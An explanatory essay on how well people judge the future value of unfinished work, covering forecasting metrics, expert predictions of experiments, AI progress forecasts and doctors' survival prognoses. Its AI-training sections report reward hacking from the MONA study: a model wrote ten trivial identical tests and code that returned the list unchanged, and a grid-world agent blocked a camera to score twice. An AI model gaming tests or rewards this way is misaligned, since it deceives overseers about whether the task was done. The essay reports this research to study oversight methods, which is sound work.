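# How accurately people judge the long-run value of intermediate steps

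## What is being judged, and how is accuracy measured?

Judging an intermediate step means estimating, before the outcome is known, how much a piece of unfinished work will contribute to a good result. Suppose a code reviewer is looking at a booking system that stores appointments but can't yet change or cancel them. She can check that it stores appointments properly. But she also has to decide whether the team should build on this code, and that depends on code nobody has written yet. The storage format may suit cancellations well, or it may force a rewrite in three months.

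Grant panels face the same problem when they judge research proposals, as do doctors judging treatment plans and mathematicians judging a lemma (a small result proved on the way to a larger one) before the theorem itself is proved. Researchers in several fields have measured how well people make these judgments, but they have not all measured the same thing, so we need to define the terms before comparing their results.

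### Value and progress

The long-run value of unfinished work is the probability that it ends in success, given where it stands now. AI research on mathematics problems uses a similar definition. For example, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) equates the quality of a partial solution with the probability that the final answer is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. When success comes in degrees, as with a treatment that adds months of life, the value is the expected result instead of the probability of success.

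Progress is the value after a step minus the value before it. Suppose 40 in 100 booking systems like this one as it was before the colleague's change would go on to reach a working release, and 55 in 100 like it as it was after the change would. The progress from the change is then 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15.

People who mean to reward progress can easily reward value instead. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from automated search, where a program keeps only the most promising partial solutions. One step starts from a strong position and lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while another starts from a weak position and raises it by 0.20. A program that ranks the results by value keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one, because the harmful step still ends in the stronger position. A grant panel runs the same risk when it scores a proposal highly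 because the laboratory is already ahead.

Both quantities also depend on who does the rest of the work. An expert programmer could rescue almost any draft of the booking system and a complete beginner could finish none of them, so the colleague's change makes almost no difference for either of them. Setlur and colleagues make this argument about AI models that complete each other's solutions. A very capable model succeeds even if the previous step merely restated the question, so its success rate doesn't measure the step's value. A very weak model fails either way. A step's value is easiest to measure when the model that finishes the job is good enough to use a helpful step but not good enough to succeed without it.

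*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner demonstration, using chess games between two teams. Each team had one strong engine and one weak engine that imitated players at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. Before every move, a coin flip decided which teammate would play. One team's strong engine was Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The other team's strong engine looked two half-moves ahead and accounted for what the weak engines were likely to do. This second team took 66.5% of the points (a draw counts half), although its strong engine took only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess.

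A strong engine judged the adapted engine's moves to be worse than Leela's. They lowered its side's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points each, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the adapted engine's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, while the identical partner on Leela's team lost 4.21. Some of that gap came from traps the adapted engine set for Leela's partner, and some from positions its own partner could handle. The best move for Leela was often not the best move for a team that included a weaker player. Human players meet the same difficulty when they study with an engine. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for them, because exploiting the advantage takes a precise sequence of moves that most players cannot find.

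Whether a step is good has no definite answer until we specify who will continue from it. A senior reviewer who imagines finishing a program herself may accurately judge a step's value for that case, when she was meant to judge its value if someone else finishes the program.

### Correct, approved, successful

Studies of judgment often conflate whether a step is correct, whether other judges approve of it, and whether it leads to success.

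An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that a step can meet a grader's criteria and still be useless for the final goal. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. A second model graded each test for validity and correctness, but nobody graded whether the tests covered the problem. Under ordinary training, when asked for a program that sorts a list, the first model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Each test was correct and would satisfy the grader, but the set was worthless as a step towards a working sorting program.

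A flawed step can also lead to success. In mathematics, language models regularly reach right answers through wrong reasoning. For this reason, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the correctness of a step should be judged separately from its chance of leading to a right answer.

The rate at which two reviewers agree, say 90 changes in 100, measures approval, and two people with the same mistaken taste will agree very often. A count of the bugs that reviewers catch measures correctness. To measure the accuracy of a judgment about long-run value, researchers have to compare it with what eventually happened, which is slow and expensive.

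### Scoring a judge

Once outcomes are known, researchers can score a judge in several ways, and the same judge may do well on one score and badly on another.

Discrimination is the ability to tell steps that will succeed from steps that will fail. The most intuitive measure is pairwise accuracy, which is how often a judge rates a step that succeeded above one that failed. Guessing gives 50%. Many studies instead report the correlation between ratings and results, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Correlations sound better than they are, because the share of the variation in results that the ratings account for is the square of the correlation. For a correlation of 0.3, that share is 9%.

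Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated reviewer gives each of 100 changes an 80% chance of working, about 80 of them work. Discrimination is a different skill, the ability to tell which changes will work and which won't. If 20 in 100 changes succeed, a reviewer who says "20%" every time without reading any of them has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

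The Brier score combines the two. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the step succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The reviewer who always says "20%" scores 0.16 when 20 in 100 steps succeed, and somebody who always says "50%" scores 0.25. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. On these steps, a judge's score of 0.12 is only a quarter lower than the score from always quoting the average.

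Errors also come in two kinds, bias and noise, which call for different remedies. Suppose a change has a 40% chance of success. If three reviewers all say 60%, they share a bias, an error in a consistent direction. If they say 20%, 40% and 60%, they have no bias on average, but their estimates are noisy, so the outcome for the change's author depends on who reviews it. One reviewer who gives different verdicts on the same change on different days is noisy too. Averaging the noisy estimates gives 40%, but averaging the biased ones still gives 60%, and adding a fourth reviewer with the same bias would not help.

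### Base rates

The base rate (the share of comparable steps that succeed) affects how much anyone can trust a judge's approval, even when the judge's skill stays the same.

Suppose a judge approves 70% of the steps that will succeed and 30% of those that will fail. If 20 out of 100 steps will succeed, the judge approves 14 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80, so 14 of the 38 approvals are right, or about 37%. If 50 will succeed, the judge makes 35 right approvals and 15 wrong ones, so 70% are right. If only 5 will succeed, the figure drops to about 11%.

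The judge is the same in all these cases. Pairwise accuracy, counting ties as half, is always 70%, and so is the overall share of correct verdicts. That share is an especially poor measure of skill when success is rare, because if 20 steps in 100 are good, a judge who rejects everything is right 80% of the time.

An approval multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of the two approval rates, here 70/30, or about 2.3. Odds of 1 to 4 become odds of about 2.3 to 4, which is again 37%. For an approval to mean that success is more likely than failure, the ratio would have to exceed 4, so a judge who still approved 70% of the good steps would have to approve fewer than 17.5% of the bad ones. In fields where most attempts fail, as in much of research, a judge needs to separate good steps from bad about that well, and one who is merely better than chance will still be wrong about most of the steps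 he approves.

### Outcomes nobody sees

All these calculations assumed that the outcome of every step is known, but usually some outcomes are unknown because rejected work stops. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, using bail hearings as an example, and pointed out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases.

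In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes consulting, as a graduate student, for a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether a machine-learning system could improve on its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record which was right. It had no such record when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, so it could not identify wrongful refusals from its data.

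In the last example, the judge approved 38 steps, of which 14 succeeded and 24 failed. The records don't show how the 62 steps he rejected would have turned out, so we can't tell from them whether he judged well or badly. If all 62 would have failed, he approved every good step there was. If all 62 would have succeeded, he approved only 14 of the 76 good steps, or 18%, along with all 24 bad ones.

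A randomized trial solves part of the problem. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomly assign loan applications to officers with or without AI assistance. On average, both groups of officers receive the same share of borrowers who would repay. So if the assisted officers approve five more of these borrowers per hundred applications, they must also refuse five fewer, even though nobody can observe whether a refused borrower would have repaid. The trial therefore measures the difference in error rates between assisted and unassisted officers, but not the error rate of either group. It also depends on the assumption that how an officer reaches a decision doesn't affect the loan's outcome.

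### Why AI researchers want to know

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earned reward. Ordinarily, an early action also gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. This lets a model discover long plans, including ones that earn a high reward in a way its designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The ten identical sorting tests are an example, because they led to reward one step later, when they made the code trivial to write.

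Farquhar and colleagues propose a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), that removes that link. MONA optimizes each step only for its immediate reward plus an approval reward. The approval reward is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing what follows, of how much the step improves future prospects, so it is an estimate of progress as defined above. In the programming experiment, the model trained this way scored worse on its own tests and better on independent ones.

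The drawback is that the model learns long plans only as far as the overseer can foresee their value. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer grading moves one at a time would have been very unlikely to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, which requires perfect foresight, the method finds an optimal strategy. They also discuss who the overseer should imagine continuing the work. In the most cautious version, she asks whether a step would help her finish the job herself. They expect her to be right more often if she assumes that the AI will continue, which allows more strategies but requires her to predict the behavior of something unlike herself.

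An experiment in a small grid world tested how good the foresight has to be. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. The approval signal was the true value of each position under the intended behavior, plus random noise. Better foresight made good behavior more consistent, but even with a lot of noise, there was some planning horizon at which the agent did the job without cheating.

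However, the noisier the approval, the further ahead the agent had to plan for itself to get anything done, and longer planning makes cheating attractive. With very noisy approval, the agent cheated more than it did with no approval signal at all. The noise also averaged zero, so the test covers scatter but not bias, such as a steady preference for steps that merely look impressive. A formula simulated the overseer in the grid world, and a fixed language model or automatic rules did so elsewhere, so the experiment measures how much error the method can tolerate, not how much error people make.

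In a small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact formula with a learned one. Heath trained classifiers to predict intended and cheating behavior in the same grid world and used the difference between their predictions as approval. As in the original study, no person graded the steps. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so insufficient training may explain much of the shortfall.

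## How well do experts predict experiments and social change before the results are known?

Social scientists have measured forecasting error by asking people to predict the results of experiments in advance. Experiments largely avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the experimenter runs every treatment in the design, including those the forecasters expected to fail.

Researchers also make such forecasts routinely. Before a trial starts, they have to choose which treatments to test and how many people to recruit, and both choices depend on a guess about the results.

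### Which treatment works best, and by how much?

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked economists and psychologists to predict how online workers would score on a dull task. The workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Nearly 10,000 people took part, in 18 groups of about 550, and their instructions differed in essentially one paragraph. For example, some workers earned a few cents per hundred points, while others earned money for the Red Cross. The researchers showed the experts the average scores of three groups paid at different rates and asked them to predict the other 15 averages. Of the 314 experts they contacted, 208 gave a complete set of forecasts.

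The average of those 208 forecasts was close to the actual scores. Its correlation with them was 0.77, so it accounted for about 59% of the variation between treatments. It was off by 5% of the average score, compared with 8% for individual experts. It was more accurate than 96% of the experts because errors in opposite directions cancel. For some treatments, most experts were closer than the average, so its advantage appears only over many predictions. Averaging just five experts' forecasts was much more accurate than using one expert's.

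In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the usual credentials didn't show which single expert might forecast as well as a crowd. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and heavily cited researchers were less accurate than others. People who had published on the topic of a treatment predicted it no better, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics. When asked who would forecast best, the experts had picked their highly cited colleagues.

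Performance on a trial question was a better guide. Non-experts who were 100 points more accurate on one simple treatment were, on average, 30 points more accurate on the rest, while for experts the difference was only 9 points. By combining this measure with signs of effort and confidence, the researchers could pick out a top fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students who beat the academic experts by 15%.

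Undergraduates, MBA students and especially online workers made larger errors than the experts when predicting scores, but all four groups ranked the treatments equally well. A typical individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. If forecasts and results roughly follow bell curves, this corresponds to picking the better of two treatments about 64% of the time. Averaging a group's forecasts raised the correlation to about 0.8, which corresponds to ordering roughly 80% of pairs correctly. The correlation was 0.95 for the online workers' average and 0.83 for the experts'.

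The online workers predicted the scores themselves poorly because they misjudged how hard people work at this task in general. Someone who guesses all 15 scores 300 points too high still ranks them correctly. A company that only wants to know which incentive to use can therefore ask almost anyone, as long as it asks a lot of people, but it has more reason to ask an economist if it also wants to know whether the incentive will pay for itself.

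### Starting from the wrong level

In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) tested whether non-experts in Germany could predict better if they were told the general level. They first surveyed about 3,100 adults on whether the government should spend more on schools, and told some of them how much it already spends. They then asked 127 economics professors and a representative sample of households to predict the answers.

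Among people who received no information, 77% wanted higher spending. The professors predicted 65% and the households 47%. The professors also predicted more accurately how the information would change people's answers. Specializing in the economics of education hardly helped, which agrees with what DellaVigna and Pope found about credentials within a profession.

The researchers told another thousand or so households that support was 78% in a similar survey in 2019. Anyone who repeated that number would have been off by one percentage point, but the average prediction rose only from 47% to 53%. The earlier result was close to a base rate, yet the households mostly stuck with their own impressions. When asked how they made their forecasts, 57% of non-experts described intuition or gut feeling.

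Economists can also start from the wrong level. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) gives the example of an experiment in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers in many countries and counted how many recipients contacted the owner.

| Money in the wallet | Economists' prediction | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
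| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists predicted the return rate exactly for wallets with the most money but were off by 30 percentage points for wallets with none. They also got the order wrong, expecting wallets with the most money to be returned slightly less often than empty ones, when they were returned much more often. Experts' success at ranking key-pressing incentives therefore doesn't guarantee that they will rank other things well. Evans and colleagues have collected 104 papers with such forecasts, covering more than 3,000 outcomes. When they checked how often forecasters identified the better of two policies, they found only that some ways of combining the forecasts beat random guessing.

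### Too much faith in interventions

The largest set of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post planned or unfinished studies and collect predictions. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzes the first 100 projects, which received 53,298 forecasts. Of the 100 projects, 66 had results.

Forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, but their average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. For example, people might expect one program to raise savings by 10% and another by 4%, when the true effects are 5% and 2%. They would have ranked the programs correctly, and halving each forecast would remove the error. DellaVigna and Vivalt propose a correction of this kind, which shrinks forecasts and gives more weight to people with a good record. If studies with disappointing effects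 take longer to report their results, forecasts may need more shrinking than the 66 finished projects suggest.

The evidence on expertise is similar to that from the key-pressing task. Academics were only slightly more accurate than other people, and expertise in a study's field didn't help. Repeat forecasters in general were no more accurate, although a panel of motivated repeat forecasters did better than the rest.

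Vivalt (2025) announced that more confident forecasters were less accurate, and noted that most earlier research had found otherwise. She followed the same people across studies and traced the pattern to a group of overconfident forecasters. The result may therefore mean that people who usually feel sure are often less accurate, not that a given person does worse when she feels sure. In the key-pressing study, the PhD students, MBA students and online workers who expected to be accurate did make smaller errors. Anyone relying on a stranger's confidence needs to know how confident that person usually is and how often he is right.

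*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) shows how large the overestimates can get. Bowen compared the forecasts of 640 behavioral scientists from five earlier projects, including the key-pressing task, with deliberately crude rules. The first three rows below come from tests of "nudges", which are small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence what people do.

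| Quantity | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week from a nudge | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people from text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Extra people per 100 who do what a government nudge recommends | 4.98 | 1.61 |
| Points lost in the key-pressing task when payment comes two weeks late | 71 | 25 |
| Chance that a published psychology finding replicates | 54% | 32% |

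In all three nudge projects, predicting that the nudges would have no effect gave a smaller squared error than the scientists' predictions did. Experience improved predictions slightly at most. Scientists who had run more than five trials still overestimated the effect of the government nudges by 2.2 percentage points.

Even the average forecast of an unlimited number of such scientists would have been less accurate than predicting that every treatment had zero effect. However many people contribute, the mean squared error of a set of forecasts is at least the square of its average error. For the gym nudges, the average overestimate was 2.32 visits, which accounts for about 5.4 of the total squared error of 6.0, while predicting zero gives an error of 0.03. In the other two projects, scatter accounted for most of the error, but the square of the average error was still larger than the error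 from predicting zero (about 5.8 versus 4.8 for vaccinations, and 11.4 versus 7.5 for government nudges). The vaccination result is the least certain of the three because only 24 people made those forecasts.

A rule that predicts zero effect for every treatment can't help anyone choose between them. Squared error depends on how far forecasts are from the actual effect sizes, and these scientists were weakest at predicting size, so Bowen's results are consistent with some real ability to rank treatments. The results matter most when somebody has to decide whether to fund an intervention at all.

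For the key-pressing task, Bowen instead drew straight lines between the three scores that the economists had seen and used them to estimate the other 15, as if workers cared only about expected pay. A typical economist's forecasts were no more accurate than these estimates. The economists knew about many psychological effects, such as people's dislike of delayed payment, and expected each to matter more than it did.

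Bowen suggests that people who study behavior overrate their influence on it because they concentrate on the treatment in front of them. One gym nudge told customers that they were "gritty". A forecaster who imagines hearing this can easily imagine going to the gym, but is less likely to think of the customer's work schedule, the weather and everything else that affects gym visits over four weeks. He also points out that researchers tend to study questions without obvious answers, so the forecasting tasks were probably harder than average.

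Still, the written plan of a study evidently contains a good deal of information about its result. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave language models the registered plans of economics studies whose results became public only after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the mean squared error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.021 squared standard deviations, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt had no human forecasts for the same questions, so we don't know whether people would have predicted the results as well. These studies also covered a wider range of interventions than Bowen's nudges, and a forecast of zero is easier to beat when more of the effects are large.

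### Will the finding hold up?

In replication forecasts, people predict whether a published result will appear again when another team repeats the study. A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Forecasters can read the finished paper, with the original data and effect size, so they have much more information than someone who sees only a plan.

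In the papers that Evans and colleagues collected, average survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.47 with whether a study replicated. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if the study replicates, did slightly better at 0.54. These correlations are respectable but account for only about 22% and 29% of the variation in outcomes.

Bowen seems to contradict this partly because he scored individuals, while Evans and colleagues used averages and market prices. In his study, 76 psychology professors and graduate students forecast the results of 44 replications. Their Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for always saying "50%". They were also badly calibrated, which worsens a Brier score much more than it weakens a correlation. On average, they gave the studies a 54% chance of replicating, but only about 32% replicated. Giving every study a 32% chance would have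 scored about 0.22 and beaten nearly all the forecasters.

Nobody knew the 32% rate in advance, and a broader set of studies produced a different one. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a much larger project that found similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. If about half of findings replicate, an average forecast of 54% is nearly right. The psychologists were seriously overoptimistic about the studies they were given, but the same forecasts might have looked well calibrated on a different set of papers.

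### Recognizing the predictable questions

In the natural sciences, experts predict results poorly on average but have a useful sense of which questions they can answer. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned recent papers in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 prediction tasks. Each task describes the setup and measurements, and experts predicted the outcome by choosing between options, giving a number or writing a short explanation. They were right about 20% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 50% that guessing gives on a choice between two treatments, because experts often had to produce a number or an explanation.

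The researchers also asked the experts to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' predictions were correct about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable, and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. A laboratory could therefore act on its experts' predictions when they rate an outcome as highly predictable, and run the experiment when they rate it as very unpredictable.

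Unfortunately, the second group must have been small. If experts were right on 80% of the questions with the top rating and at least 5% of all others, an overall rate of 20% means that at most a fifth of the questions had the top rating. On the great majority of questions, the experts were mostly aware that they didn't know the answer.

One possible reason these ratings worked, when confidence on the Social Science Prediction Platform was a warning sign, is that the ratings concern the question. Confidence also reflects forecasters' opinions of themselves, which for some people are too high whatever the question. The subject may also matter, because chemists can often tell whether a known mechanism settles the result, and social science may have fewer such mechanisms.

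The language models in the same test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26% overall. They were right about 20% of the time whether or not they rated an outcome as predictable. Vivalt found better calibration in economics, mostly with newer models. She asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors.

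### Predicting social and political change

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few weeks, and the experimenters controlled nearly everything except the participants' behavior. Political and social change takes longer, and nobody controls it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying political forecasts in the 1980s. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock had noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would follow. They couldn't all be right, so being highly respected didn't guarantee accuracy. Tetlock therefore collected experts' predictions and compared them with events. Bowen cites this work among the evidence that simple models often forecast political events at least as well as experts do, and this was part of his reason for testing behavioral scientists in the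 same way.

More recently, the Forecasting Collaborative tested social scientists in two tournaments, with 86 and 120 teams. The teams predicted trends such as political polarization, support for political parties and life satisfaction over the following year. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, a business school publication, each team received three years of past data on the topics it chose and could revise its forecasts after six months using new data.

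On average, the social scientists did no better than members of the public or simple statistical models, such as a continuation of the past average. The social scientists had the same past data that the models used, and each team chose its own topics, so the result is hard to attribute to missing information or unfamiliar subjects.

The more accurate teams had expertise in the particular topic, brought together several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. The benefit of topic expertise is surprising, since expertise in a field made no difference on the Social Science Prediction Platform or in the key-pressing task. Perhaps a specialist in polarization knows how much polarization normally changes in a year, which is what a trend forecast requires. There may be no equivalent knowledge for a treatment that nobody has tried before. The success of teams that used simple models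 and past data fits this explanation, since their methods were similar to the statistical benchmark.

Forecasting on public platforms has a better record. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, describes a study of about a million questions from four platforms, on subjects from business to geopolitics. Overall, events with a forecast probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. This is excellent calibration, but the forecasts combine many people's judgments, and those people can choose questions they think they understand. The horizons also ranged from hours to years, and a forecast made a few hours before an event can use information that nobody had a year earlier. The study found overestimates and underestimates in some highly consequential areas, so good overall calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration on any one subject.

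### Forecasts of AI, and the direction of error

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress, including his own, and found that nearly everybody had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reckons a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

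Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters, but several of his forecasts were still far too low. In August 2025 or soon after, he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July.

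The largest errors were about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous unsolved questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. If the solution is correct, the squared error of his forecast is 0.86, more than three times the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

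Some forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast was accurate on some tests and too low on others. For FrontierMath, it was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a cybersecurity test, it was 62%, and the result was 82%. For simple computer tasks, it was 60%, which looked fairly close to the initial result of 66.3%, but a later correction raised that result to 72.6%.

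Informed people made very different forecasts about FrontierMath at roughly the same time. Respondents in Epoch's survey expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his own panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The forecasts depended heavily on who was asked, and a good record in geopolitics turned out to be a poor way to choose forecasters.

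Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks negligible.

Twenty wrong forecasts in this record may amount to little more than one mistake. If one faster trend lies behind the test scores, the revenue and the mathematics, anyone who failed to foresee it would miss all three. The overestimates on the Social Science Prediction Platform are better evidence of a general habit because they come from dozens of separate studies. Forecasters also didn't underestimate everything about AI. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they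 were right.

The direction of error seems to depend on the subject. Behavioral scientists expected too much of nudges, and German economists expected too little support for school spending. AI researchers underestimated progress in their own field, apparently by decades in mathematics, so the errors can't all be explained by experts exaggerating the importance of what they study.

A more promising explanation is that people give the wrong weight to the past. The typical nudge does very little, and forecasters who concentrate on the details of a particular nudge give too little weight to that record. AI had recently been changing fast, and forecasters who expected a return to the slower trend gave too much weight to the older record. This explanation is tentative, and it offers little help to a forecaster who doesn't know which past to use. But it explains why no single correction works everywhere.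 Shrinking forecasts towards zero would have improved nearly every prediction about the gym nudges, while shrinking the AI forecasts towards no progress would have made most of them worse.

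## How accurate are doctors' prognoses, and when do statistical rules do better?

A forecaster who doesn't know how much weight to give the past can use a formula to set the weight. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether formulas would improve predictions about people. He compared two ways of combining the same facts about a case, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test scores. A professional combines them using judgment in clinical prediction, while a fixed rule combines them in statistical prediction. For example, a rule might add two points for one symptom and one point for another, then predict a relapse if the total is above five. Researchers check both predictions against what happened.

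Meehl's question was only about combining information, which is a different skill from gathering it. He could find no more than 20 comparisons, and in all but one the statistical rule did about as well as the professional or better. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* counted 136 studies on a wide range of subjects, and the rule almost always did as well or better.

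In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that statistical rules were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies and professionals in 6% to 16%. In the rest, about half the studies, the two were about equally accurate. A later meta-analysis covered only mental health practitioners and drew on 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the most rigorous of those studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

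An advantage of about a tenth is modest, but even a rule that is only as accurate as doctors is useful, because a clinic can apply it to thousands of patients without paying anyone to judge each case.

### How long dying patients will live

Survival predictions are an especially good test of doctors' accuracy because researchers eventually learn the outcome for nearly every patient. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, telephoned doctors who had just referred a patient to one of five hospice programs in Chicago and asked for their own best guess about the patient's survival, which could differ from what they had told the patient. In all, 343 doctors made predictions about 468 patients.

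Only 20% of the predictions were accurate, even though the researchers counted a prediction as accurate if actual survival was within a third of it. Another 63% were too long and 17% were too short. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.28, so the predictions accounted for about 8% of the variation in survival.

Christakis and Lamont report that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. This figure is the average of each patient's ratio of predicted to actual survival, so a patient who dies after two days when the doctor expected 60 contributes a ratio of 30. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, a later review by White, Reid and colleagues (2016), gives the medians, which better represent a typical case. Median predicted survival was 77 days and median actual survival was 24, about a threefold overestimate. Even when doctors predicted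 30 days or less, their predictions averaged nearly twice the actual survival.

The doctors may have been even more optimistic about their dying patients who weren't in the study. American patients qualify for hospice if their life expectancy is six months or less, so the study mostly missed people whose doctors wrongly expected them to live for years.

Other studies found errors of very different sizes. White and colleagues reviewed 42 studies with more than 12,000 predictions. When clinicians chose from a list of time ranges, they were right between 23% and 78% of the time. When they predicted a specific length of time, the median prediction was too long in 13 studies and too short in five. Pooling these studies would give a median prediction of 44 days and a median survival of 25 days, but the reviewers advise caution because the patients and methods varied widely.

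Doctors can be much better at ranking patients by how long they will live than at predicting how many days each has left. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* describes a Japanese study of 2,036 patients in which only 35% of predictions were accurate by the same standard and 45% were too long, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.69. A doctor with that record could sensibly decide which of two patients should get the next hospice bed, even if both survival estimates were wrong.

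A correct prediction can also come too late to be useful. *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care* is a nationwide study of Dutch patients who received state-funded terminal care because a doctor estimated they had less than 90 days to live. Of these estimates, 87.6% were correct, but half the patients died within 15 days. Some doctors may have foreseen the death well in advance but applied for the care late, so misjudgment may not fully explain the short survival.

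### Experience and familiarity

In the Chicago study, Christakis and Lamont found that the most experienced quarter of doctors had 63% lower odds of being too optimistic rather than correct, and 78% lower odds of being too pessimistic, after adjusting for other differences between doctors and patients. Without the adjustment, years in practice made no important difference. White and colleagues also found mixed evidence across studies. Experienced oncologists did better in one study, several others found no effect, and no profession was consistently the most accurate.

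Doctors seemed to predict less accurately the longer they had known the patient. Each additional year raised the odds of an overly pessimistic prediction, compared with a correct one, by 12%. Christakis and Lamont suggest that a doctor less personally invested in the patient might predict more accurately. In a commentary on the study, the physician Julia Smith writes that doctors grow attached to patients and hate to admit that death is near. Attachment could explain excessive optimism, but the 12% increase was in excessive pessimism, so it needs another explanation.

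One study in the review by White and colleagues found that the length of the relationship with a patient had no effect on accuracy, but that nurses who had assessed the patient in the previous 24 hours predicted better than nurses who hadn't. A doctor who has followed someone for ten years may therefore have no advantage over a colleague who examined the patient this morning. Asking both is probably better, since two studies in the review found that teams were more accurate than individuals.

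### "How long?" and "how likely?"

Clinicians look much more accurate when researchers ask them for probabilities. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,833 patients with incurable cancer in England and Wales. Each patient's doctor and nurse separately estimated the chance that the patient would still be alive on each of several future dates.

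| Days ahead | Doctors' average estimate | Nurses' average estimate | Patients still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| 7 | 83.2% | 84.5% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 58.2% | 59.8% | 60.3% |
| 60 | 43.1% | 45.0% | 43.2% |

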